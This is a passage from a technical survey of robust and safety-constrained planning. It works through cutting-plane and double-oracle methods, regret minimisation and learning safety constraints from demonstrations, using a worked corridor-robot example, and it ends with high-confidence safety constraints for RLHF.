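> z⁺ = z − (1/(n + 1)) · Pg / √(gᵀPg)
>
> P⁺ = (n²/(n² − 1)) · (P − (2/(n + 1)) · PggᵀP / (gᵀPg))

The new ellipsoid is shorter in the direction of the cut, by a factor of n/(n + 1), and slightly longer in the other n − 1 directions. Its volume is smaller by a factor of

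> (n/(n + 1)) · (n²/(n² − 1))^((n−1)/2) < e^(−1/(2(n+1)))

This factor depends only on n, so the oracle's choice of hyperplane cannot slow the method down. If the search starts in a ball of radius R, after 2n(n + 1) ln(R/ε) steps the remaining region has less volume than a ball of radius ε. All safe plans that earn more than the best one found so far lie in that region, so together they also occupy less volume than that ball. The number of steps grows with the square of n instead of exponentially.

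For the corridor robot, n is 2. The table shows the first four queries when the absolute errors add up to at most 0.1 and the search starts from a circle around all the plans.

| Query | Plan | Reward | Worst-case cost | Plans that the method keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 6.00 | 0.367 | Those that earn at least 6.00 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444, 0) | 8.22 | 0.522 | Those that cost less under (0.7, 0.3, 0.1) |
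| 3 | (0.381, 0.434, 0.185) | 6.78 | 0.421 | Those that cost less under (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) |
| 4 | (0.343, 0.255, 0.402) | 5.76 | 0.363 | Those that earn at least 5.76 |

The third query comes close to the optimum of (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), but the fourth moves away again. Each cut leaves an ellipse with 77% of the previous area, so ten cuts leave about 7%. The basic loop found the exact optimum with its third candidate.

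The method is even slower on large problems. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, n is 9,000 and each cut is guaranteed to remove only about 0.006% of the volume. Starting from a radius of 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.1 billion steps to reach ε = 0.001. The method is important mainly for theory. Leonid Khachiyan used it to show that linear programs are solvable in polynomial time, and researchers have since extended this result to many discrete problems (Lee, Sidford and Wong, 2015, *A Faster Cutting Plane Method*).

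### A planner as an oracle

In 1981 Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver used the ellipsoid method to show that, under mild conditions on the size of a convex set K, an efficient routine for separating a point from K yields an efficient routine for maximising a linear function over K, and vice versa. The steps above maximise a linear reward using only a separation oracle.

Conversely, suppose the designer can maximise any linear function over K. To separate a point y from K, the designer needs a direction w in which y lies further out than every point of K.

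1. Guess a direction w and find the point x* of K that maximises w · x.
2. If w · x* < w · y, then w separates y from K.
3. Otherwise, w · (y − x*) is zero or less, whereas every separating direction gives a positive value. The point x* therefore supplies a cut that excludes w, and the ellipsoid method can continue the search among the remaining directions.

An ordinary planner maximises a linear function over the set of occupancy measures, since it finds the policy with the highest return for a given reward function. By this equivalence, the designer can use the planner in place of the flow equations. With the planner and a worst-case oracle for the uncertainty set, the designer can solve the robust problem to any fixed accuracy in a number of calls polynomial in n. This is useful when the designer has fast planning software, such as a shortest-path program, but the full linear program is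 too large for a general solver. Huang and colleagues also use the ellipsoid method to learn a safe policy from expert behaviour.

Later methods need far fewer calls. Lee and colleagues compare them on a standard task. Given a convex set inside a box of radius R, the algorithm must either find a point in the set or prove that the set contains no ball of radius ε. The table gives the bounds up to constant factors, with κ = nR/ε.

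| Method | Oracle calls | Other arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method (1979) | n² log κ | n⁴ log κ |
| Vaidya's method (1989) | n log κ | n^3.37 log κ |
| Lee and colleagues (2015) | n log κ | n³ times a power of log κ |

Pravin Vaidya's method keeps the polytope that the cuts form instead of enclosing it in an ellipsoid, which would add back volume that the cuts had removed. It queries the polytope's volumetric centre. Each point in the polytope has an ellipsoid around it whose shape depends on the point's distances to the cuts, and the volumetric centre is the point whose ellipsoid is largest. The method also drops cuts that have little influence on the ellipsoid.

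For the problem with 9,000 unknowns, replacing n² by n reduces the bound on oracle calls by a factor of thousands. Lee and colleagues' method needs the same order of magnitude of calls as Vaidya's, but in expectation, because it is randomised. It reduces the remaining arithmetic by estimating how the influence of each cut changes instead of recomputing it. At n = 9,000, the lower exponent reduces the bound on arithmetic by a factor of about 30, before constants and logarithms. These worst-case bounds do not show that either method would outperform the basic loop on a typical planning problem.

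### Cuts on the constraint multipliers

A problem with thousands of state-action pairs may have only two or three safety limits. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, by Egor Gladin and colleagues, exploits this by applying Vaidya's method to the multipliers, which are the weights on the safety costs. With m known cost functions there are m weights, so the method searches in m dimensions regardless of the number of states.

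For each choice of weights λ₁, …, λₘ, let the dual function be the largest value that any policy achieves for

> return − Σᵢ λᵢ (total cost i − limit i) + τ · entropy

The entropy measures how random the policy's actions are, and τ is a small positive number. Like the support function, the dual function is convex. If τ is instead zero and some policy stays strictly below every limit, the minimum of the dual function equals the best return that the limits allow. Each step of the algorithm does the following.

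1. Choose the weights at the volumetric centre of the region that the cuts leave.
2. Solve an ordinary planning problem with the reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ and the entropy bonus, using a policy-gradient method.
3. Measure how far the resulting policy lies above or below each limit. These m numbers determine the direction in which the dual function falls, and so they give a cut. If the policy breaks only one limit and meets the others exactly, the cut removes all lower weights on that cost.

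At the end, the algorithm solves the planning problem once more with the best weights it has found and returns that policy.

The entropy bonus removes the corridor robot's tie at weight 40/3, where a planner could return an unsafe mix of corridors 1 and 2. Each weight now has a unique best policy, which chooses corridor i with probability proportional to exp((rᵢ − wcᵢ)/τ). For τ = 0.1, a weight of about 13.56 gives the nominal optimum (1/3, 2/3, 0) almost exactly.

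Gladin and colleagues prove that the error in the dual function shrinks in proportion to e^(−ζT/(2m)) after T steps, where ζ is a constant in Vaidya's method. The lost reward and the constraint violation also shrink exponentially, though more slowly. This is called linear convergence, because each additional correct digit takes about the same number of steps. Earlier methods need a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the optimum and the limits. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, and that under the policies the planner returns, the frequencies of state visits settle quickly from any starting state.

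The number of steps depends heavily on the constant ζ. The theory requires ζ to be about 10⁻⁷, at which halving the dual error for two limits would take about 28 million steps. The paper notes that ζ is usually nearer 0.1 in practice, in which case 28 steps would be enough. When the agent must estimate values from samples, the paper's comparison gives the method a sample bound that grows as 1/ε⁴. This is better than the 1/ε⁵ of AR-CPO, which it builds on, but worse than the 1/ε³ of PMD-PD, another competitor.

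The experiments used Acrobot, a simulated chain of two links that the agent must swing up to a given height, with two added constraints. Over 10 random seeds, the cutting-plane method reached a higher total reward than AR-CPO at a similar speed. In a second test, with discounted rewards and costs, it converged faster than AR-CPO. In that test it took 40 policy-optimisation steps for each choice of weights, while AR-CPO worked best with one. The experiments covered only one environment and one competing method, and both costs were known.

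The method suits a short list of cost functions, because each one needs its own weight and the number of steps grows in proportion to m. A continuum would need infinitely many weights. A designer could instead generate cost functions with the basic loop and solve each master problem with this method, which would help if the policy is a neural network and the master problem can't be solved as a linear program.

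If U is convex, any collection of weights on functions in U reduces to one total weight on a single function in U. For example, when the absolute errors in the corridor costs add up to at most 0.1, the last master problem puts a weight of 10 on (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and a weight of 5 on (0.7, 0.3, 0.1). Together these equal a weight of 15 on the blend (0.633, 0.367, 0.1), which is also in U. If three parameters describe U, the designer can therefore also search over just four numbers, even though U contains a continuum of functions. Gladin and colleagues do not analyse this search, and their guarantee does not automatically extend to it.

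### Growing a list of policies and a list of costs

With a weight of 15 on that blend, every corridor has the same net reward of 0.5 per trip. An ordinary planner may then return any corridor, but only the right mixture of its answers is safe and optimal. One way to find such mixtures is to store the planner's answers and combine them with a small linear program.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed this idea for a robot that must cross a mapped building while an opponent hides sensors in it. Each sensor placement defines a cost function that is high where the robot is visible. The robot cannot detect the sensors, so it chooses a distribution over paths that minimises its expected cost under the worst placement. In this zero-sum game, the robot's pure strategies are deterministic policies and the opponent's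 are cost functions.

Their first algorithm stores only policies. A master problem finds the mixture of cost functions that is worst for the policies found so far, and a planner returns the best policy against that mixture. This reverses the roles in the basic loop, since each cut now comes from a policy and the unknowns are the opponent's probabilities. The master problem must still contain every cost function. If the opponent places two sensors among 100 positions, there are 4,950 cost functions, each with an entry for every state-action pair.

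The double-oracle algorithm grows both lists. It starts with one policy and one cost function and repeats four steps.

1. Solve the small game restricted to the two lists, which gives a mixture p of policies and a mixture q of cost functions.
2. Use the planner to find the best policy against q. The opponent can guarantee this policy's cost by playing q, so it is a lower bound on the value of the game.
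3. Use the worst-case oracle to find the worst cost function for p. The robot can hold its cost to this level by playing p, so it is an upper bound.
4. Stop if the bounds are close enough. Otherwise, add the new policy and the new cost function to the lists.

With finitely many policies and cost functions, the process must stop, because every round that does not close the gap adds something new.

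*Optimal Mixed Strategies for Cost-Adversarial Planning Games* (Horčík, Torralba and colleagues, 2022) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A traveller chooses among three roads that cost 1, 5 and 53. A robber waits on road 1 or road 2 and takes 100 if they meet. Suppose both players' lists start with road 1.

- In the first round the traveller would pay 101. The best response is road 2, at a cost of 5, so the value lies between 5 and 101.
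- In the second round the traveller takes road 2, and the robber's best response is to wait there.
- In the third round both players have both roads on their lists. The traveller picks each with probability 1/2, and the robber waits on road 1 with probability 0.52. The expected cost is 53. Neither player can do better, so the bounds meet.

Road 3 has a cost of 53 whatever the robber does, so it is just as good, but the algorithm never has to add it to the list.

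McMahan and colleagues tested their algorithms on a grid map of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University, with 16 directions of movement from each cell. The planner was Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. They compared their algorithms with solving the full linear program in CPLEX, a commercial solver. Times are in seconds, averaged over five runs on a 1 GHz computer.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program | Double oracle | Rounds |
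|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 | 15 |

The double-oracle algorithm was 12 to 30 times faster on the smallest grid. The larger ratios overstate its advantage because CPLEX was running short of memory on those problems. The times also exclude the overhead of calling CPLEX from the oracle algorithms. Much of the gain comes from the planner, which solves shortest-path problems far faster than a general solver. The planner accounted for at least 90% of the running time. The version that stores only policies was slower on every problem, especially those with many cost functions. On the largest grid, which has almost a million state-action pairs, storing 32 cost functions takes about 236 megabytes.

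The robot in these tests has no separate task reward with a safety limit, but a designer can adapt the method to include them. The master problem then maximises the task reward r over mixtures of the listed policies and imposes the limit for each listed cost function cᵢ. If the list starts with a baseline policy, the master problem always has a solution. The planner then adds the best policy for the reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ, where the λᵢ are the master problem's multipliers.

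The planner's answer gives an upper bound on the robust optimum. A robustly safe policy has a cost of at most d under each cᵢ, so its reward cannot exceed the best net reward plus dΣλᵢ. For the corridor robot, the weights 10 and 5 give a bound of 0.5 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.5, which equals the robust optimum. The reward of a mixture of listed policies is not an upper bound, because it may be less than the robust optimum.

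The method assumes that the robot learns nothing about the costs along the way. *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (McMahan, 2006) proposes a compromise for robots that can sometimes detect a sensor. The planner considers observations only at a few important states, such as corners where a sensor is likely. The problem size then grows exponentially with the number of those states but only polynomially with the rest of the map.

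### How many rounds double oracle needs

The double-oracle method tends to stop early when there are few good strategies. Horčík and colleagues cite a theorem that every such game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses a small number of strategies. For a fixed accuracy and range of payoffs, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies available. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) relies on a similar pattern in real road networks, where equilibria often use few routes. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a variant whose guarantee depends on the number of strategies that matter instead of the total.

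The double-oracle algorithm can need many rounds even when the equilibrium uses few strategies. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) use a game in which two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players pick n − 1. If the players' strategy lists contain numbers up to M, no best response exceeds M + 1, so the largest listed number rises by at most one each round. When the players choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, a game with 20 moves has about a million numbers, and the expected number of rounds from a random start is of the same order.

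Zhang and Sandholm also note that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. In their examples both players make a sequence of moves, whereas an adversary who chooses a cost function moves only once, so the proofs do not directly show how slow the method can be for robust planning. The proofs do rule out a general guarantee based on the size of the equilibrium alone. A designer should therefore monitor the two bounds rather than assume that the method will finish quickly.

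The method also extends to continuous strategy sets, although the argument that it must stop because there are finitely many strategies no longer applies. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Game-Theoretic Robot Allocation on Graphs* (2023) uses the method to divide robots among locations and deletes low-probability strategies to keep the restricted game small.

### Off-the-shelf planners

Horčík and colleagues apply double oracle to classical planning, where actions have deterministic outcomes and the planner looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Researchers describe planning problems in a standard language, and any general planner that reads the language can solve them. Horčík and colleagues add a finite list of cost functions from which an adversary chooses, and call the result a cost-adversarial planning game.

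If the adversary chooses the extra cost function gᵢ with probability qᵢ, a plan's expected cost equals its cost under the single function c + Σ qᵢgᵢ, where c is the base cost. The planner therefore solves an ordinary problem with that function and needs no modification. To find the adversary's response, the program tries every function on the list.

These games are not quite zero-sum, because the adversary does not gain the traveller's base cost. In the road example, the robber receives none of the 53 that the traveller pays for road 3. The base cost depends only on the traveller's plan, so adding it to the adversary's score never changes the adversary's best response. The modified game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria.

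In one case study by Horčík and colleagues, a ranger patrols a park where a poacher sets a snare each day. The ranger must return to base within a limited distance and can't visit every location. In one scenario, the best strategy mixes four patrol routes with probabilities of 0.416, 0.25, 0.166 and 0.166. They report finding equilibria in most cases where current planners could solve the underlying problem with fixed costs. The planner therefore appears to be the main bottleneck, which matches the timings for the robot.

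### Minimising regret

Worst-case planning can be very cautious about a task reward. Suppose there is no safety limit, corridor 1 earns between 4 and 10 per trip, and corridor 2 earns 6. A robot that maximises its worst-case return always takes corridor 2. If corridor 1 turns out to earn 10, the robot has given up 4 per trip.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier instead minimise the largest such loss, or regret. In this example, the best policy by this measure takes corridor 1 on two thirds of trips. Its regret is 1.33 per trip whether corridor 1 earns 10 or 4. Its worst-case return is 4.67, compared with 6 for the cautious robot.

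In Regan and Boutilier's master-oracle loop, each constraint pairs a reward function with a rival policy, so the oracle's problem contains a product of two unknowns. They remove the product with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For any fixed reward function some deterministic policy is optimal, so the program can represent the rival with a variable for each state-action pair that equals 1 if the rival takes that action in that state and 0 if not. Linear constraints make the value of each state equal the value of the action the rival takes there, and a large constant switches off the constraints for the other actions.

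This oracle is slow because it has one integer variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. A faster version lets these variables take fractional values. This makes the rival's computed value unreliable, but the reward function still belongs to the uncertainty set. The program keeps that reward function and solves an ordinary planning problem to find the rival's true value. In tests on random problems, the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. The approximate oracle can miss a violated constraint, so the loop may stop too soon and underestimate the regret.

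No exact method is likely to be fast in general. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Their algorithm lists every policy that is optimal for some reward in the set, since only these can be worst-case rivals. Each policy is optimal on its own region of the reward set, and the algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours until it has visited them all. The oracle then solves one linear program per rival. The algorithm lists the policies orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but there can be very many of them.

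### Asking about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide which questions to ask a person about an uncertain reward function. Each question asks whether the reward of one state-action pair is at least the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. One strategy selects the pair with the widest range. The other multiplies the width of each range by how often the current plan or its worst-case rival visits the pair, and selects the pair with the largest product.

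They tested both strategies on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the questions from a hidden true reward function. The strategy based on visits found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Its policy was near-optimal after fewer than 50, but proving this took longer. At the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty (the total width of the ranges) remained, because the strategy asked nothing about most state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few. The strategy that always halved the widest range reduced the uncertainty to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

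A second test, with 900 state-action pairs, involved dividing computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. When the robot's plan maximised the worst-case return instead, the same visit-based strategy spread its questions over 68% of the pairs and reduced regret more slowly. Regan and Boutilier computed the worst-case plans with a version of double oracle, which took much less time than computing regret, so using regret saves questions but requires more computation. They also simulated only correct answers, although they point out that people find it hard to put precise numbers on their preferences.

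### Why low regret does not keep a limit

Regret compares a policy with the best alternative under the same function, while a safety limit is a fixed amount. If every corridor's cost is 0.35 higher than its estimate, corridor 3 costs 0.45. Always taking corridor 3 then has zero safety regret, because no other policy is safer, but it breaks the limit of 0.4. The robust optimum (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) has a nominal cost of 0.3625, which meets the limit even though its safety regret under the nominal costs is 0.2625, the difference between its cost and corridor 3's.

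Adding the same amount to every cost does not change any policy's regret, because the amount cancels when the policy's cost is compared with another policy's. A designer who tracks only regret would therefore see no harm in an error shared by all the costs, such as one from a sensor that misses near-collisions in every corridor, even though that error can make every policy unsafe.

Regret is more suitable for the task reward, and a designer can minimise it subject to a robust safety constraint. The master problem then contains both kinds of generated constraint. However, if the regret oracle leaves the rival unrestricted, the rival can earn reward that no safe policy could. Even if the corridor rewards are certain, a rival that always takes corridor 1 earns 10, so the robust optimum appears to have a regret of 3.5 although no safe policy earns more than it does. Requiring the rival to meet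 the robust constraint removes this excess, but the best safe rival may have to randomise, and the 0-or-1 variables in Regan and Boutilier's oracle can represent only deterministic policies.

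## Uncertainty sets learned from demonstrations and human feedback

The methods so far need someone to supply an uncertainty set. Regan and Boutilier narrow theirs by asking a person about one reward at a time. Watching people who already do the task well is often easier. Their behaviour rules out many reward functions but usually leaves more than one, and those that remain form an uncertainty set.

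### Rewards under which the expert does well

Suppose a short list of features φ(s, a) describes each situation, such as the type of terrain under a robot, and the reward is the weighted sum w · φ(s, a) with unknown weights w. The feature vector of a plan x is

> f(x) = Σ φ(s, a) x(s, a)

and the plan's return is w · f(x), on the scale of x.

Huang and colleagues assume that an expert comes within ε of the best possible return under the true weights. The expert-consistent set R contains all weights, each between −1 and 1, that fit this assumption:

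> w · f_E ≥ w · f(x) − ε for every plan x,

where f_E is the expert's feature vector. This is a convex set with infinitely many defining inequalities. Those for deterministic policies imply the rest, but a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such policies, so nobody can list them.

With a planner, the designer can test weights w without the list, by finding the best plan under the reward w · φ. If that plan beats the expert by more than ε, then w is outside R, and the plan's inequality is a cut that excludes w. If it doesn't, no other plan does either, so w is in R.

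The demonstrations can come from several experts, even in different environments. Each expert's demonstrations give inequalities computed with the dynamics of that expert's environment, and w has to satisfy them all. The agent may also work in an environment no expert has seen, as long as the features and their weights stay the same.

### Two routes

A worst-case planner that learns from an expert does not necessarily copy the expert. Huang and colleagues show this with an example in which an agent can take a top or bottom route and there are two candidate reward functions.

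| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top route (the expert's choice) | 100 | 70 |
| Bottom route | 90 | 90 |

With ε = 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert, because the expert is optimal under the first and 20 short of the best return under the second. The worst-case planner takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70. Apprenticeship learning, a form of imitation, looks for a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every candidate reward. The bottom route earns 10 less than the expert under the first reward, so the imitator takes the top route.

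If blends of the two reward functions are also candidates, the planner leaves the expert's route for any ε above 0, which means that even the slightest doubt about the expert changes the plan. For ε up to 20, the top route's worst return under the consistent functions is 90 − ε, whereas the bottom route always earns 90. This suits a designer who values the guarantee, but a designer who thinks the first reward far more likely gives up almost 10 points for it.

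### Searches inside searches

To find the best worst-case plan, Huang and colleagues maximise z over pairs (f, z) such that some plan achieves the feature vector f and z ≤ w · f for every w in R. The ellipsoid method from the previous section proposes the pairs, and an oracle checks each one.

1. Decide whether any plan achieves f, using the planner as a separation oracle. If no plan does, this gives a cut.
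2. If a plan does achieve f, find the w in R that minimises w · f. This is a second ellipsoid search, and each of its steps runs the planner to test whether the current weights belong to R.
3. Accept the pair if z ≤ w · f for these weights. Otherwise, return this inequality as a cut.

The result is a feature vector, which must still be converted into a policy. When the first step confirms that a plan achieves f, the planner has already returned policies whose feature vectors have f as a weighted average. A small linear program finds the weights, and the agent picks one of these policies at random, using the weights as probabilities.

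If the planner is exact and runs in polynomial time, the whole procedure also runs in polynomial time. This theorem is notable because the agent and the adversary can both have exponentially many pure strategies. But each outer step runs complete ellipsoid searches, which Huang and colleagues concede takes a lot of computation in practice.

### Following the perturbed leader

The faster algorithm treats the problem as a repeated game. In each round, the planner finds the best policy against the sum of all the adversary's earlier weights, plus random noise. The adversary then picks the weights w in R that are worst for the sum of the earlier feature vectors, also with noise. After T rounds, the agent picks one of the T policies at random and follows it.

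The averaging works because neither side can regret its choices much in hindsight. Let b be the most that either side could have gained per round by playing its best fixed strategy throughout. Under any w in R, the average policy earns at least the average return during play minus b. That return is in turn at most b below what the best fixed policy would have earned, which is at least the optimal worst-case return. The total loss is therefore at most 2b. For k features, Huang and colleagues bound it, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, by

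> k² (6 + 4√(ln(1/ξ))) / √T

The bound is loose. With five features and 90% confidence, it is 4.6 after 5,000 rounds. If each state has exactly one terrain type, all returns lie between −1 and 1 on this scale, so the bound is uninformative until T is far larger. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10 million rounds. In a test on a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on a desktop computer. For the adversary's step, the tests replaced the ellipsoid method with a cutting-plane method that queries the analytic centre of the remaining region.

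If the planner is approximate, the weights accepted by the test for R may not form a convex set. The planner may miss a plan that beats the expert, so the test can accept two weight vectors and reject the point halfway between them. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm still works, with a small additional loss, if the planner's error is bounded.

### Terrain that the expert never crossed

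In the main experiment, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, each with a reward between −0.5 and 0, to reach a goal worth 10. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth, unknown terrain. Over 100 runs, the worst-case policy never entered the unknown terrain and favoured the same known terrains as the expert. A baseline that assigned the unknown terrain a random reward between −1 and 0 often crossed it. When each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the worst-case policy kept further away from the unknown terrain but occasionally slipped into it.

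The policy avoided the fifth terrain because the expert's behaviour contains no information about it. No inequality in R limits how bad the terrain can be, so the adversary assigns it the lowest weight in the assumed range. The agent would also avoid a harmless terrain if the expert's behaviour contained no information about it.

A second experiment shows a drawback of this caution. An agent balances a pole on a cart, on a track with a blue block on the left and a yellow block on the right. Each step on the blue block subtracts 2 from the agent's reward, and each step on the yellow block adds 2. An agent that learned only from an expert who had encountered the blue block stayed in a narrow range between the blocks. When it also learned from an expert who had encountered the yellow block, it moved further to the right. The theorems do not cover this result because the planner was Q-learning,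 a trial-and-error method with no known error bound here.

### Adding a safety limit

Huang and colleagues optimise the worst-case return without a separate limit on a safety cost, but their framework can include one. Let the safety cost be v · φ(s, a), with the weights v known only to lie in a convex set V. The linear program gains the constraint v · f ≤ d for every v in V, where d is the limit. In the second step, the oracle also searches V for the weights that maximise v · f and, if the plan exceeds the limit, returns v · f ≤ d for those weights as a cut. If a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a point lies in V and return a cut when it does not, the whole procedure still runs in polynomial time.

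V is harder to obtain than R. An expert who is nearly optimal for the task reward may incur safety cost right up to the limit d, so this expert's behaviour does not show that the safety cost is nearly as low as possible. A designer could learn V in the same way as R only from someone who aims to minimise harm, and even then the behaviour would not determine the scale of v relative to d. Most people who do a job safely have a different aim and merely stay within the limit, so each of them supplies a single inequality, v · f_E ≤ d.

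### Learning a limit from safe demonstrations

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) work with this weaker information in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their demonstrators share the same safety limits but pursue different goals, such as drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance from other cars. Each limit has the form v · f(x) ≤ d, and the designer doesn't know the goals, v or d.

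The CoCoRL method forms the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature vectors f₁, …, f_k. A plan's feature vector f lies in this hull if and only if the plan satisfies every linear limit that all the demonstrations satisfy.

To prove one direction, suppose f lies in the hull, so that f = Σ λᵢfᵢ for some non-negative weights λᵢ that sum to 1. If v · fᵢ ≤ d for every demonstration, then v · f = Σ λᵢ(v · fᵢ) ≤ d.

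For the other direction, suppose f lies outside the hull.

1. Let p be the point of the hull nearest to f, and let v = f − p.
2. Every point q in the hull satisfies v · q ≤ v · p. Otherwise, a small step from p towards q would stay in the hull and come closer to f.
3. Set d = v · p. Every demonstration then satisfies v · fᵢ ≤ d.
4. The plan breaks this limit, because v · f = v · p + v · v, which is greater than d.

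If a plan lies outside the convex hull of the demonstrations, some hyperplane v · q = d separates it from them. This hyperplane could be the true limit, since it is consistent with the demonstrations, so no set of plans larger than the hull is certain to be safe. Requiring plans to stay in the hull is therefore a robust constraint whose uncertainty set contains every pair (v, d) consistent with the demonstrations.

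For the corridor robot, suppose three operators have driven it safely. One always used corridor 2, one always used corridor 3, and one split trips evenly between corridors 1 and 3. The hull of their plans contains every plan that uses corridor 1 no more often than corridor 3, so it excludes the nominal optimum (1/3, 2/3, 0). Under the costs (0.8, 0.4, 0), all three operators stay within the limit of 0.4, but the nominal optimum costs 0.533. The best plan in the hull earns 6 per trip, compared with 7.33 for the nominal optimum.

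Lindner and colleagues compute the faces of the hull and pass them to a constrained planner as ordinary cost limits. The number of faces can grow very quickly with the number of features. If the planner is a linear program, the designer can instead add the λᵢ as unknowns, only one per demonstration, and require f(x) = Σ λᵢfᵢ.

### Why a learned penalty does not replace the limit

Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to learn from demonstrations, looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrated policy optimal. Lindner and colleagues show that this can fail no matter how good the algorithm is. In their example, an agent has two actions and may use each at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them with equal probability. A reward function that makes this policy optimal must reward both actions equally. But then always taking the first action is also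 optimal, even though it exceeds the limit on that action.

Learning a shared penalty to add to each demonstrator's own reward doesn't help either. Suppose one demonstrator values both actions at 1, another values the first at 0 and the second at 1, and each must choose the two actions with equal probability to be safe. No single penalty explains both demonstrators, because the first demonstrator's behaviour requires the same penalty on both actions, while the second's requires penalties that differ by 1. Similarly, in the corridors, no fixed weight on the safety cost could reproduce the limit.

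The experiments compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning, one of which was given the demonstrators' true rewards. In 10 × 10 grids with 20 possible goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, none of the three learned safe policies. CoCoRL returned safe policies throughout and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. The results are averages over 100 random seeds.

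Lindner and colleagues also tested an idealised imitator that stored the demonstrated policies and chose the best one for each new goal. It matched CoCoRL until the dynamics changed. When the demonstrators' moves sometimes went in a random direction but the agent's did not, the stored policies visited different cells and became unsafe. CoCoRL stores feature vectors instead of actions, so it stayed safe by computing a new policy whose feature vector lay in the hull under the new dynamics.

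The driving test used a simulated four-way intersection with synthetic demonstrations and five random seeds. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL achieved high returns while keeping to the limits. It also learned to drive straight on safely from demonstrations of left and right turns, and it stayed safe when aggressive drivers replaced defensive ones in the surrounding traffic. The reward-learning methods mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. When CoCoRL's optimiser could not find a policy within the hull, the car stood still before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. This fallback accounts for part of CoCoRL's safety record, though the policies the optimiser did find were all safe too.

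### Imperfect demonstrators

CoCoRL's safety guarantee holds even when the demonstrators are safe but unskilled, though the hull may then be too small to contain a good plan. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, require a nearly optimal expert. If the expert's return is more than ε below the best possible, the true reward lies outside R.

If the demonstrators are exactly optimal for their own linear rewards, the hull eventually contains the best safe plan. In the corridor example, the set of plans safe under the nominal costs has four corners. The bound by Lindner and colleagues requires 349 demonstrations for a 95% chance that the hull contains the best safe plan for a new goal drawn from the same distribution, though four well-chosen ones would be enough.

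They extend this result to noisy demonstrators, who choose among safe policies with a probability that grows exponentially with the return. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise parameter of 1, the bound is about 47 trillion demonstrations. The proof also appears to treat a probability density as the probability of a single policy. If the policies form a continuum, a noisy demonstrator has zero probability of choosing an exact corner of the safe set, so some loss will remain after any finite number of demonstrations. The claim that the average loss tends to zero is more plausible, because demonstrations eventually fall close to every corner.

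Unsafe demonstrations cause more harm, and Lindner and colleagues name them as the main limitation. If one more operator always uses corridor 1, the hull grows to include every plan, and the robot takes corridor 1 on every trip at a nominal cost of 0.6. Small violations cause limited harm, because if no demonstrator exceeds the limit by more than some amount, no average of their demonstrations does either.

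The limit applies to a policy's expected cost, which the designer has to estimate from individual runs, so in a small sample even a safe demonstrator can look safer than they are. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed, but its proof omits a square from a standard inequality. For 100 demonstrators, three features, one limit and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 456 runs from each demonstrator to keep the total cost within 0.5 of the limit with 95% probability. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly gives 1,520. Few people will repeat the same behaviour that often. A more cautious construction keeps only the plans that lie in the hull for every possible position of the true feature vectors, but with few runs this set can be empty.

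### A safety test for language models

Human feedback for language models mostly comes from comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. In Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people make separate choices for helpfulness and harmfulness. One neural network learns a reward from the helpfulness choices, and another learns a cost from the harmfulness choices. Training then maximises the language model's average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero.

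Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets this limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a guarantee by dividing the prompts into two groups. They use the first group for training, with a constraint that is deliberately pessimistic:

> average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

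Here τ is the allowed average cost, and K depends on the sample sizes and the required confidence. K is larger than a single statistical test would need because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts, and some look safe by chance.

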